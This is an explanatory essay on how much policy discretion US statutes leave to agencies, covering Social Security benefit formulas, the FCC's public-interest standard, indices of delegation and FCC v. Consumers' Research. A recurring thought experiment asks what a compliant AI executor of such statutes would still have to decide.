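# How Much Policy Discretion Statutes Leave to Administrators, and What a Compliant AI Would Have to Decide

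## What Congress writes and what it leaves to agencies

Administrative law governs what government agencies may do and how courts check them. In the United States, Congress passes federal statutes, and agencies such as the Social Security Administration and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, apply most of these statutes to people and firms. Congress seldom writes down everything an agency will need. When Congress gives an agency or the President authority to make a decision it did not make itself, lawyers call this a delegation. An agency's policy discretion is its freedom to choose among actions that the statute allows.

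Congress usually delegates to save time. The Congressional Research Service (2021), Congress's research staff, explains that members can settle the large questions without debating every technical detail. They keep some control over the result through the procedures they require agencies to follow. Agency officials then have to settle the details. If an AI system did an official's work, obeyed the law and its lawful superiors, and had no aims of its own, how much it had to decide would still depend on how much Congress had left open.

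### From statute to decision

A bill becomes a statute when both houses pass it and the President signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. An agency then usually writes rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the default procedure, called notice and comment: the agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency then publishes a final rule and explains it. The APA also has a more formal procedure, but agencies issue the vast majority of their rules through notice and comment, according to Garvey (2017), in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*. A final rule binds everyone it covers, much as a statute does.

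An agency can also decide cases one at a time, which is called adjudication. The FCC's procedure for station licences, in section 309 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, is a typical example. For most applications, the FCC must announce that it has accepted the application and wait at least thirty days before granting it. A rival, or anyone else with a recognised interest, may petition the FCC to deny the licence and must support the petition with sworn statements. If the filings leave no substantial question of fact and the grant would meet the statutory standard, the FCC grants the licence and briefly explains why. Otherwise it must hold a hearing, at which the applicant normally has to prove its case.

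Enforcement comes later, when somebody breaks a rule or a complaint arrives. The FCC can fine a broadcaster, revoke its licence, hold the violation against it at renewal, or do nothing. Finally, a person harmed by the decision can usually ask a federal court to review it.

One proposed railway shows how long agency review and litigation can take. In May 2020 a coalition of Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new rail lines, for permission to build about 88 miles of track to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires agencies to assess a project's environmental effects before deciding on it, so the Board held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and published an environmental statement of over 3,600 pages, most of it supporting material and replies to comments. It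 gave final approval in December 2021. Environmental groups and Eagle County, Colorado, through which more oil would travel, challenged the approval in the federal appeals court in Washington, which threw it out. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025, five years after the application. This account comes from the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025).

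### A formula and a phrase

This section compares two provisions that Congress wrote decades apart and that officials still apply every day. The first sets the basic monthly Social Security benefit. Under the text that the Social Security Administration publishes as *Computation of Primary Insurance Amount*, the benefit is "90 percent of the individual's average indexed monthly earnings" up to a first threshold, plus 32 percent of earnings between that threshold and a second, plus 15 percent of earnings above the second. Congress set the thresholds at $180 and $1,085 for 1979 and had them rise each year with an index of average national wages. For people who first become eligible in 2026, the thresholds are $1,286 and $7,749, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026).

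For a worker who becomes eligible in 2026 with average earnings of $5,000 a month, adjusted for wage growth over the career, the formula adds 90 percent of the first $1,286 ($1,157.40) to 32 percent of the remaining $3,714 ($1,188.48). The agency must round the total of $2,345.88 down to the next dime, $2,345.80. If the worker claims at 62 instead of the full retirement age of 67, another fixed schedule cuts the payment to 70 percent of that amount. Two clerks who disagree about whether the formula is fair will still get the same answer. Congress made the contestable choice itself when it decided that low earners should recover a larger share of their wages than high earners. Administrators exercise very little judgment in this calculation, though they exercise plenty elsewhere in the Social Security system, above all in deciding whether a claimant is too disabled to work.

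The second provision, section 309, governs broadcasting and requires the FCC to determine "whether the public interest, convenience, and necessity will be served" by granting a licence. If the FCC finds that they will, it "shall grant" the application, so nearly all its discretion is in making that finding. Congress gave it no number or formula to use. *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* (Brotman, 2017) traces the history of the phrase and finds that Congress, the courts and the FCC itself had been unclear about its meaning for decades.

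Over those decades the FCC has based quite different policies on the same mandate. It once required stations to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld this "fairness doctrine" in 1969, and the FCC later dropped it without needing a new statute. From 1969 on, the FCC also developed a policy against deliberate news distortion, case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025) follows one complaint under that policy, which a nonprofit law firm made in October 2024 about a CBS interview with Kamala Harris, then Vice President. On January 16, 2025, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau denied the complaint because the allegations were "insufficient". The presidency then changed hands, and the Bureau, acting under the same statute, asked CBS for the unedited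 transcript and video. CBS had handed them over by February 3, and two days later the FCC found that publishing them and inviting comment would serve the public interest. The investigation was still open that December.

Officials still disagree about what "the public interest" means. In May 2026 the FCC said in a public notice that broadcasters must serve their local communities rather than "the private interests of national networks", and that it would not hesitate to give a licence to somebody else. Commissioner Anna Gomez replied that the public interest "does not mean this administration's interests", as TV Technology reported in *FCC Reminds Broadcasters of Their Public Interest Obligations*.

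Even here, the FCC's discretion has limits. Section 326 of the Communications Act denies it any "power of censorship", which courts have read to stop it from vetting programmes before broadcast, though it may consider past programmes when a licence comes up for renewal. The First Amendment limits it further. Within those limits, the FCC can still choose between opposite policies. In November 2025, seven former FCC chairs and commissioners petitioned the agency to repeal the news distortion rule that its current leadership was promising to enforce.

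### Five kinds of choice

"Discretion" covers several different things, and they call for different abilities in whoever exercises them. A statute can leave open:

- *The meaning of a word.* NEPA calls for a "detailed" statement of environmental effects. Somebody has to work out what "detailed" means.
- *The level of a standard.* The FCC once required stations to originate a minimum percentage of their non-network programming locally. Having decided to have a minimum, it had to pick the percentage.
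- *The weighing of uncertain facts.* Nobody could know in 2021 how much extra drilling the Utah railway would bring about. The Board's statement put the greenhouse gases from such activity at up to about 0.8 percent of the national total, a high-end estimate of things that might never happen.
- *The order of priorities.* An agency has more complaints than staff and must choose which to pursue first, or at all.
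- *The application to one case.* The news distortion policy covers only deliberate falsification, with evidence from outside the broadcast. Whether the editing of one interview meets that description is a separate matter from whether the policy is a good one.

A single decision can involve most of these. To rule on the CBS complaint, officials had to decide what counts as distortion, assess the evidence and have a reason to spend time on the case.

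### Interpretation and policy discretion

Unlike the other matters Congress leaves to agencies, the meaning of a word in a statute is an interpretive question, which a court may answer for itself. Policy discretion begins once a judge has settled what the words permit. The agency may still have several lawful options, and the judge is not supposed to choose among them.

The APA separates questions of law from exercises of discretion. Under 5 U.S.C. § 706, the reviewing court must "decide all relevant questions of law" and must also set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". In the second check, called arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court looks at whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave reasons for its choice. A judge who would have chosen otherwise must still uphold a reasoned decision.

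An agency can therefore go wrong in two ways, which *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"* distinguishes. It exceeds its discretion when it does something the law does not permit. It abuses its discretion when it makes a permissible choice for a reason the law rules out. The lawmakers would have had no complaint if it had made the same choice for a legitimate reason. In a few areas the law does not limit the reasons at all. If the Army may post a private anywhere for any reason, the decision is "committed" to the Army's discretion, and a court has no standard to judge it by.

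So choosing a lawful option is usually not enough. An official who chose among lawful options by tossing a coin would probably fail arbitrary-and-capricious review, because the official would have no reasons to give. Congress can authorise random selection, though, and it did so in broadcasting and telecommunications. Section 309 of the Communications Act allowed the FCC to award licences by lottery among qualified applicants. That authority ended for most licences in July 1997, and the section now requires an auction for most competing applications. Officials don't choose the winner of an auction, but they do design it, and Congress told them to pursue rapid deployment of new services, wide distribution of licences, payment to the public and efficient use of the airwaves, without saying how much of one goal to give up for another.

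The railway case shows how hard it can be to tell an interpretive question from policy discretion. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, treated the meaning of "detailed" as a question of law for the courts, but treated whether this particular statement was detailed enough as a question for the Board, to which courts owe "substantial deference". The *Harvard Law Review* comment objects that the Court had no principled basis for dividing the questions this way. The comment argues that the Court could have defined what a detailed statement must contain, as it has done with words at least as vague ("tangible object", "modify"), and that it spent only a few sentences explaining why it did not. The objection has force, because the label now determines how closely a court reviews the agency's decision. The label mattered less when courts deferred to agencies on both law and policy. The comment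 cites a study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein of cases about two agencies, in which courts upheld the agency about 64 percent of the time on either kind of question.

Still, a court could hardly determine from the word "detailed" how many pages a study needs on wetlands, so some of that choice has to be the Board's. The majority also decided a question that was more plainly a matter of interpretation. It held that NEPA does not require the Board to study the oil wells and refineries at either end of the line, because those are separate projects. Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, reached the same result with a simpler argument. She read the Board's own statute as not allowing it to refuse a railway because of what customers would ship on it, so studying the drilling could not have changed the decision. In her view, Congress had already removed the choice that the challengers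 wanted the Board to make.

Judges have three further doctrines for policing delegations. Under the intelligible-principle test, they ask whether Congress gave the agency enough guidance. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide what the words mean. Under the major questions doctrine, they ask whether the power an agency claims is too large to infer from vague words. In 2025 the Supreme Court reaffirmed the intelligible-principle test, and Justice Kavanaugh pointed to the other two doctrines as separate limits (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, 2025). These doctrines limit what an agency may lawfully do, but the agency still has to choose among the lawful options.

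### The compliant AI executor

In this thought experiment, a compliant AI executor is a system that carries out the statute and its superiors' lawful instructions and adds no aims of its own. This definition sets aside the worry that an AI might pursue goals its operators never gave it. It does not settle whom the system obeys, and those it might obey can disagree.

Some conflicts are easy to resolve. If an agency head ordered the executor to pay 85 percent on the first slice of earnings where Congress wrote 90, the order would be unlawful and the executor would ignore it. If a court has ruled against the agency in a case, the executor follows the judgment in that case even if it would have read the statute differently. But in December 2025 the federal appeals courts were split over whether the FCC's system of fines is constitutional. Until the Supreme Court resolves such a split, an executor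 that enforces one statute nationwide has to decide how to act in places where no court has ruled.

A conflict between the President and the agency head is harder, because lawyers dispute the answer. Some argue that the President may direct any decision his subordinates make, because the Constitution vests the executive power in him. Others argue that the statute controls. Section 309 gives the finding about the public interest to "the Commission", so the President may press his opinion on the FCC but may not make the finding for it. Stack (2015), in *An Administrative Jurisprudence*, derives support for a restrictive view of the President's power from rule-of-law principles, authorization first among them, but counts that view among the contested positions. An AI executor could not stay neutral, because obeying the President and obeying the official whom the statute names each rest on a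 theory of the Constitution. Before the first conflict arose, somebody would have to build in one of those theories or have the system stop and ask a court.

Even with a settled chain of command, obedience would not make a compliant AI's conduct consistent. In the FCC's Enforcement Bureau in the winter of 2025, it would have closed the CBS complaint in mid-January and reopened it soon afterwards, following its superiors' instructions both times. Without instructions, it would have had to rule on the complaint using the statute and the FCC's old decisions on news distortion.

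## How much of the statute book delegates: the counts

Most statutes fall somewhere between the Social Security formula and the broadcasting licence standard. Researchers have tried to measure where, mostly by counting words or clauses. *Nondelegation* (Gordon, 2019) put the U.S. Code, which collects federal statutes, at about 22 million words and the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects agencies' rules, at more than 103 million, almost five times as many. That ratio is a poor guide to how much agencies decide, because an agency can write many pages of rules to carry out an instruction that left it almost no choice.

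*How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* (Clouser McCann and Shipan, 2021) covers significant federal laws from 1947 to 2016, using a database of agencies' regulatory activity and text searches. More than 99 percent of the laws delegated authority to an agency, and the number of agencies given authority per law rose over time. So major laws differ mainly in how much they delegate, which a yes-or-no count does not measure.

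### The discretion index

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, built a measure of how much a law delegates that many later researchers have copied or criticised. They began with 267 important enactments from 1947 to 1990, a list that the political scientist David Mayhew drew from newspapers' year-end roundups and historians' later judgments. They added the important laws of 1991 and 1992 and dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and laws whose published summaries were too thin, which left 257.

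For each law, they counted the major provisions listed in *Congressional Quarterly*'s summary. The average law had about 45, of which 11 or 12 gave the executive branch discretionary authority. They then checked for fourteen kinds of constraint, including expiry dates, spending limits, reporting duties, public hearings and a requirement that Congress approve the agency's decision. They counted each kind at most once per law, and the average law had between four and five. In their book of the same year, *Delegating Powers*, they conceded that the coding relied to some extent on individual judgment, which they tried to limit with written rules.

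The index has three steps:

- Delegation ratio: *r* = delegating provisions ÷ all major provisions
- Constraint ratio: *c* = (kinds of constraint present ÷ 14) × *r*
- Discretion: *d* = *r* − *c*

A hypothetical law has 40 major provisions, 12 of which let an agency decide something, so its delegation ratio is 12/40, or 0.30. If it has seven of the fourteen kinds of constraint, *c* is 7/14 × 0.30 = 0.15, and *d* is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. The value of *d* would range from 0.30 with no constraints to zero with all fourteen. Even at zero, the agency would still be making all twelve decisions.

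The 257 laws scored 0.18 on average. Only nine scored above 0.5, and 25 scored zero. Fifteen of those 25 were tax, Social Security or minimum-wage laws, and the rest included the laws that made Alaska a state and created the Martin Luther King holiday. Most of the highest-scoring laws dealt with health, education, the environment, defence and foreign affairs. Epstein and O'Halloran concluded that Congress delegates moderately, and more in some fields than in others.

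Laws passed under divided government, when the President's party did not control both houses of Congress, scored about 0.04 lower for discretion than other laws, after adjustment for the kind of committee and the complexity of the subject. That is roughly a fifth of the average score. Discretion was high in the 1960s and low in the 1980s. The share of delegating provisions stayed fairly constant over the postwar period, and scores fell because Congress attached more constraints.

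### Counting by machine

Coding laws by hand is slow and requires expert readers, so later researchers have used software. In *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020) used a parser, a program that labels the parts of speech in a sentence and identifies the subject of each verb. They then wrote rules that classify "The Governor shall act" as a delegation, "the Governor may act" as a permission and "the Governor shall not" as a constraint.

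To check the method, the researchers ran the software on more than 150 European Community acts that the political scientist Fabio Franchino had coded by hand. Its counts of delegations accounted for 44 percent of the variation in his counts, but its counts of constraints accounted for only 6 percent. It did better on American text, agreeing with the researchers' own blind coding of a sample of delegations more than 80 percent of the time.

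They applied the method to the laws of all fifty states across the twentieth century. After a state introduced a merit system, which protects civil servants from political hiring and firing, its statutes contained about 15 percent more legal provisions. In a separate test of delegation to governors, they adapted Epstein and O'Halloran's formula and found that legislatures delegated more when one party held both chambers and the governorship.

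These rules count tasks as well as choices. "The Commissioner shall round each benefit down to the next dime" and "the Commission shall determine whether the public interest will be served" would each count as one delegation, although an official needs only arithmetic to apply the first and needs a communications policy to apply the second. The two tests also use the same sentences in opposite ways. In the merit-system test, Vannoni and colleagues took more provisions of every type, including delegations, as a sign of less discretion.

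Other researchers have automated more of the work. Shaffer (2021) used a neural network to extract which bodies may do what, and to whom, from nearly all the federal laws enacted in the period studied. For European Union law, *Understanding Delegation through Machine Learning* uses machine learning to estimate authority and constraint, and *Identifying Delegation and Constraints in Legislative Texts* (Pagano, Franchino and colleagues, 2024) combines hand-written rules with software that recognises named bodies. Such methods can cover far more law than a team of readers can. But if researchers train a model to reproduce hand-coded scores, any mistake in the coding scheme carries over to the larger count.

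A different approach starts from the regulations and works back to the statutes they cite. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A database to track the administrative state like never before* reports more than 56,000 delegations across the Code of Federal Regulations and classes 37 percent of them as general grants of power. The foundation campaigns against broad delegation, and the 37 percent depends on where it draws the line between general and specific. Its companion report, *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions* (2025), uses the statutes behind major rules from two years to argue that Congress can give detailed directions and often has. But it accepts that Congress will almost never set technical limits in statutes, such as the permitted concentration of lead in drinking water.

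### What a count leaves out

Suppose one law has 50 major provisions, and only one delegates, letting an agency license an entire industry "in the public interest". A second law also has 50 major provisions, and 25 of them let an agency settle small matters such as the layout of a form. If neither law constrains the agency, the first scores 0.02 and the second 0.50, even though an administrator would face nearly all the hard choices under the first.

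Something similar happened with a real law, the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, which had 71 major provisions in the sample and scored zero. Yet section 7805 required the Treasury to write all the rules needed to enforce the Code. That kind of clause is so routine that a summary of major provisions would probably leave it out. The Treasury has since written many rules. In the Pacific Legal Foundation's database, regulations cite one Treasury provision almost 4,000 times, more than any other general delegation. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, compared the length of statutes with that of the regulations derived from them and ranked the laws that empower the tax service as the most "amplified". It also found that relatively few statutes account for most regulations and that many produce none.

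Small clauses like these may also explain why the two studies of major laws disagree. Epstein and O'Halloran found that about 10% of the laws delegated nothing, while Clouser McCann and Shipan, who searched the text itself, put the share below 1%.

The constraints are harder to defend as a measure because most of the fourteen kinds concern procedure. Suppose that one of the seven constraints in the invented 40-provision law is a duty to report to Congress. The law scores 0.15 with that duty and would score 0.17 without it, but the agency has the same options either way. John Huber and Charles Shipan argued in a 2002 study, quoted by Vannoni and colleagues, that an official can file a report or consult a group and still choose almost any policy, but cannot safely depart from a specific instruction in the statute. Epstein and O'Halloran themselves gave an example of a limit on substance, a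 law that confines farm price supports to between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark, but none of their fourteen categories is designed to record such a range. The long decline in their index came from added constraints, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

Procedures can still influence officials indirectly. A hearing or consultation lets interest groups complain to Congress, and officials who expect complaints may avoid provoking them. Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight, and it depends on officials caring about their budgets and careers. A compliant AI executor would hold the hearing and file the report, but the prospect of an angry committee would affect its choice only if its superiors told it to consider that.

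Franchino (2023), in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, questions whether the constraint ratio, which he used in earlier work, is valid at all. One problem is that the index applies every constraint to the whole law, so an expiry date on one minor power lowers the score for all the others. He notes that some newer work separates constraints on a whole act from those tied to a particular power. Bolton and Thrower add that the index covers a small subset of legislation and overlooks key aspects of those bills. Every count also depends on what is treated as one provision. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), which compares American and German law, reports no clear consensus on what a unit of law is and warns that the choice of unit has far-reaching consequences for any analysis.

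Delegations differ in how many people they affect, what the agency may do to them, how long the power lasts and how much guidance comes with it, and even a perfect count would put all of these on one scale. A statute can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969, which concerned the military draft, scored 1.00 on the index, and so did a 1961 appropriation for an Inter-American programme. Agencies may also have discretion over timing. *Handmaidens of the Legislature* matched almost 350 statutes with thousands of regulations and found evidence that agencies act quickly when Congress expressly orders a rule, and that their internal considerations matter more when Congress leaves them more freedom. Instead of counting clauses, *Where Is Presidential Power?* relies on experts' assessments of how much discretion presidents have. This can account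 for the importance of a power, but it makes the result depend on the experts' judgment.

### Why legislators delegate

Critics of delegation say legislators delegate to escape blame. The law professor David Schoenbrod has argued for decades that Congress takes credit for a popular goal and leaves an agency to impose the costs. Some critics therefore want courts to enforce more strictly the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not hand over its legislative power. Walters and Ash (2023), in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?*, use the name "Field of Dreams Theory" for the idea that Congress will legislate if judges build the doctrine.

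Epstein and O'Halloran reply that a Congress bent on avoiding hard choices would delegate taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage, but it writes the details of those laws itself. This is evidence against the claim that Congress avoids every hard choice, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it avoids only the thankless ones. Tax law lets legislators hand out favours, such as a provision in a 1997 law that would have saved a single Texas businessman $84 million over five years. In airline safety, legislators get little credit when planes fly safely and a great deal of scrutiny when one crashes. Epstein and O'Halloran themselves say that the heavily delegated fields offer legislators only political downside, which the blame theory also predicts.

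The evidence that legislators delegate because officials know more is mixed. Committees that held more hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran used as a sign of a complex subject, produced laws with more discretion. But committees also hold hearings to win support for a bill, so the number of hearings is a rough guide to complexity. If state legislators delegated mainly because of officials' expertise, they should have written less detailed laws once a merit system had made the civil service more professional, but they wrote more detailed ones. Vannoni and colleagues explain this as a response to lost control, since legislators could no longer rely on firing officials who strayed.

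Congress can also delegate to get around its own committees. In 1930 it set tariff rates itself in the Smoot-Hawley Act, and the industries that wanted protection largely supplied the numbers. Four years later it let the President lower those rates in trade negotiations. In the postwar sample, laws gave the executive more discretion when the views of the committee that reported them were further from those of its party as a whole. Epstein and O'Halloran read this as the full chamber preferring an agency's judgment to that of an unrepresentative committee.

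The best-supported explanation is that legislators delegate to people who share their policy preferences. Divided government is associated with less discretion in the federal sample and less delegation to governors in the states. Franchino had earlier found a similar pattern in Europe, where member states delegated more to the European Commission when their own preferences converged. These are correlations, but they come from studies of different legislatures that used different coding methods.

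This last reason for delegating depends on the official having policy goals. Epstein and O'Halloran defend broad delegation in airline safety by arguing that the regulator's goals are nearly identical to Congress's. A compliant AI executor would have no policy goals. If it held the regulator's job, legislators would instead have to ask whether they shared the goals of whoever instructed it.

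## Telephone subsidies and the intelligible-principle test

The Constitution grants "all legislative Powers" to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine the Supreme Court reads this as barring Congress from giving those powers to others. Nearly every major law delegates something, so judges need a way to tell lawful delegations from unlawful ones. Since 1928 they have used the intelligible-principle test, which requires Congress to give the agency a general policy and boundaries to guide its choice. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a 6–3 decision in June 2025, the Court applied the test to a charge that appears on many American phone bills.

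### The charge on the phone bill

Telephone companies earn more in cities than in the countryside, because more customers share the fixed costs. For most of the twentieth century, regulators set rates for long-distance calls and business lines above cost so that local and rural service could stay cheap. A New York brokerage that made many long-distance calls helped pay for the phones of homeowners in Fishkill, a small town upstate. The arrangement faltered once rivals to AT&T entered the long-distance market.

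In 1996 Congress replaced the hidden subsidies with an open one. Section 254 of the Communications Act requires every carrier of interstate telecommunications to contribute to "specific, predictable, and sufficient mechanisms" that preserve and advance universal service. The money goes into the Universal Service Fund, which pays for four programmes. Lifeline cuts low-income customers' phone bills, usually by $9.25 a month. High Cost pays companies to serve rural and other expensive areas. E-Rate subsidises connections for schools and libraries, and Rural Health subsidises them for rural hospitals and clinics.

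Congress described universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and left the FCC to set that level periodically. In choosing services, the FCC "shall consider" four criteria: how essential a service is for schooling, health or safety, whether a large majority of households already subscribe to it, how far carriers are deploying it, and whether it fits the public interest. Congress also listed six principles on which the FCC "shall base" its policies, including affordable rates, reasonably comparable service in rural and urban areas, and sufficient support. The FCC may add principles consistent with the Act and has added two, one on treating rival companies and technologies neutrally and one on supporting advanced services such as broadband.

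Four times a year the FCC turns all this into a percentage, called the contribution factor:

Contribution factor = the Fund's projected expenses for the quarter ÷ contributing companies' projected revenue for the quarter

Each company pays the factor times its projected interstate and international revenue. If the factor is 25 percent, a company that expects $100 million in such revenue pays $25 million. Companies may pass the cost on to their customers. A private nonprofit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), estimates the expenses and adds up the companies' revenue forecasts. The FCC reviews these figures, publishes the factor and has fourteen days to change it.

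Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, challenged the factor of 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022. It argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, and that the FCC had then given its own power to a private company. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit doubted that either step was lawful but ruled only on the combination, which it held unconstitutional.

### From barium dioxide to sex offenders

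The intelligible-principle test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a dispute over the tariff on the chemical barium dioxide. Congress had set the tariff at four cents a pound and let the President raise or lower it by up to half to equalise production costs at home and abroad. He could change the rate only after finding certain facts. The Court unanimously upheld the law because Congress had laid down "an intelligible principle" that the President had to follow.

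Seven years later the Court struck down two delegations, both in the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. In *Panama Refining*, the President had a narrow power to ban shipments of certain oil, but Congress had not explained what the power was for or when he should use it. In *Schechter Poultry*, he could approve "codes of fair competition" for any trade in the country, guided only by general aims such as rehabilitating industry. The Court has not struck down a delegation to a public official under the doctrine since.

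The Supreme Court has upheld some very loose standards. Congress may tell an agency to regulate in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, to stop companies from distributing voting power "unfairly or inequitably", or, as in the air-quality case *Whitman* (2001), to set standards "requisite to protect the public health". Judges read such phrases in context. In 1943 the Court held that "public interest" took its meaning from the purposes and requirements of the Communications Act. The FCC has since based opposite broadcasting policies on the same words, which is hard to reconcile with that holding. Congress must also give more guidance when it grants a power that affects the whole economy than when it grants one over a technical detail.

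In 2019 the Supreme Court seemed close to abandoning the test. *Gundy v. United States* concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how new registration rules applied to sex offenders convicted before Congress passed it. Justice Kagan, writing for four Justices, read the law as requiring him to register them as soon as feasible, and concluded that this was an intelligible principle. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, would have returned to older rules, under which Congress must make the policy itself but may let officials fill in the details, make a rule depend on facts that officials find, or give them tasks that are not legislative. Two Justices joined him, and Justice Alito, who voted to uphold the law, was willing to reconsider the test in another case. Justice Kavanaugh had not taken part, but he soon wrote that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration, so five Justices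 might have voted to change the test.

### Why "sufficient" was enough

Kagan wrote the majority opinion in *Consumers' Research*, and Kavanaugh joined it. She considered separately how much the FCC may raise and what it may spend the money on.

The challengers argued that "sufficient" sets a minimum but no maximum for the amount the FCC may raise. Kagan answered that it sets both. If you ask a friend to order enough food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrive, the friend has not followed instructions. The FCC may therefore raise only what its programmes need, allowing for forecasting errors.

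But this ceiling depends on how the statute defines the programmes, because if universal service could mean anything, any sum could be sufficient. Kagan found the limits in the list of beneficiaries and the criteria for services. On her reading, the FCC may generally subsidise a service only if it is essential, affordable and already in wide use, and each condition is mandatory. The conditions stay the same even as technology changes the services. Any principle that the FCC adds must fit with the rest of the statute, so it can narrow the FCC's discretion but not enlarge it.

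Kagan also cited the spending record as evidence that the FCC had stayed within bounds. In constant dollars, the programmes cost $7.4 billion in 1999 and $8.4 billion in 2024. Gorsuch started from 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan replied that some programmes were only just starting that year. Her baseline is better for measuring later growth, though the FCC also largely chose the size of the programmes at launch.

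### The argument over a number

The challengers mainly asked for a special rule requiring Congress to set a rate, a cap or some equivalent number for taxes. The Court had refused such a rule in *Hampton* and again in 1989, in a case about charges on pipeline companies. Kagan added that a new rule would endanger many other laws. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, charges its regional banks an amount "sufficient to pay its estimated expenses", and Congress set no figure for that charge.

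Applying the rule to taxes but not fees would not help much, in her view, because the two are hard to tell apart. Banks pay for deposit insurance and benefit from it, but depositors and everyone else who relies on a stable banking system also benefit.

Kagan's most effective argument was a hypothetical law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion. That law would contain a number but restrain the FCC far less than section 254 does. Gorsuch conceded part of this but thought even a silly cap has value, because every member of Congress would have to defend it to voters. His point is about accountability more than discretion, since voters would know whom to blame under such a law, but the FCC would have more to decide than it has now.

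### Gorsuch's dissent

Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued that section 254 fails the test, without asking the Court to abandon it. Everyone agreed that the amount of guidance Congress must give depends on the power it confers, and taxation is among the greatest powers a government has. The Constitution even requires revenue bills to begin in the House of Representatives. He argued that the contributions are taxes because the FCC takes money from carriers and gives it to others. A fee, by contrast, pays for a benefit to the payer or a cost the payer imposes, so it has a natural limit that a tax lacks.

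He then noted that Congress had set exact rates for the first federal excise on spirits in 1791 and a 3 percent rate for the first income tax in 1861. He found no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had prescribed the rate. The government's exceptions, in which Congress fixed a total sum instead, all concerned direct taxes on property. Yet the contribution factor had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent in 2025 without any change in the statute.

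That comparison is less damning than it looks, as he partly acknowledged, because the factor rises when spending rises or when the revenue it applies to falls. The analyst Billy Jack Gregg, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected to Reach Record 42.3%* (2026), says that revenue fell from about $75 billion in 2003 to $32.3 billion in 2025.

Gorsuch's argument about the words of the statute was stronger. Congress told the FCC to "consider" the criteria, and since 1997 the FCC had held that it must consider all of them but need not find each one met. Courts have usually read "consider" that way too. He accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it, and warned that the new reading put existing programmes at risk, including one that subsidises fast connections that most households had not yet bought. Kagan's reading is possible, but it is not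 the natural one. She answered that the criteria are part of the definition of the services the FCC may fund, and that the government's lawyer had agreed at argument that each must be met.

The majority upheld the statute, but if Gorsuch read it correctly, the decision also reduced the FCC's discretion, because the FCC could previously trade one criterion against another and now has to satisfy each. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case (2025) describes this as indirect enforcement of the nondelegation doctrine, in which judges narrow a statute instead of striking it down.

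The majority did not rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers without applying the usual criteria. Kagan explained that the challengers had made no argument specific to them. The FCC had cited the provisions in 2024 when it decided to pay for Wi-Fi hotspots that students and library users could take home. Gorsuch took the majority's silence as a sign that even it had doubts about them.

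### Kavanaugh's reasons for keeping the test

Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion in full and wrote separately to explain why he accepted the intelligible-principle test. He wrote that Presidents have used discretion under statutes since 1789, and that a President who does so within limits set by Congress is exercising executive power. A broad enough grant would give away Congress's own power, but how broad is a matter of degree. He suggested that the test had survived because nobody could agree on a workable replacement, or because a stricter test might weaken the President. Schoenbrod (2025), a longtime critic of delegation, likewise writes in *The Supreme Court's Job after FCC v. Consumers' Research* that the objectors "offered the Court no workable test".

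Kavanaugh also thought that *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine had eased the problem. A commentator on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog considers this the likelier reason the Court's interest in reviving the nondelegation doctrine has faded. Kavanaugh would apply the nondelegation doctrine even more lightly in foreign affairs and national security, because the President has his own constitutional powers there. Gorsuch accepts some version of that exception.

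The rest of the concurrence concerned independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot remove at will. Kavanaugh asked whom voters could blame for such an agency's decisions. He proposed either letting the President remove the heads or applying a stricter nondelegation rule, perhaps one requiring Congress to approve the agency's rules. He did not think the FCC was independent, because no statute protects its commissioners from removal. So for him, a delegation is acceptable partly because an elected official controls how the agency uses it.

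### What the founders thought

Consumers' Research told the Court that it could win under the existing test, so the Justices did not have to decide what the Constitution originally meant. Scholars have disputed that meaning for years. In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argue that the founding generation had no nondelegation doctrine. They say that officials who made rules under a statute were executing it, and that the early Congresses passed dozens of laws granting broad authority with little guidance. Kavanaugh cited several such laws. Congress had the President regulate pensions for wounded soldiers in 1789, let three officials grant patents for inventions they thought "sufficiently useful and important" in 1790, and let the President impose embargoes in 1794.

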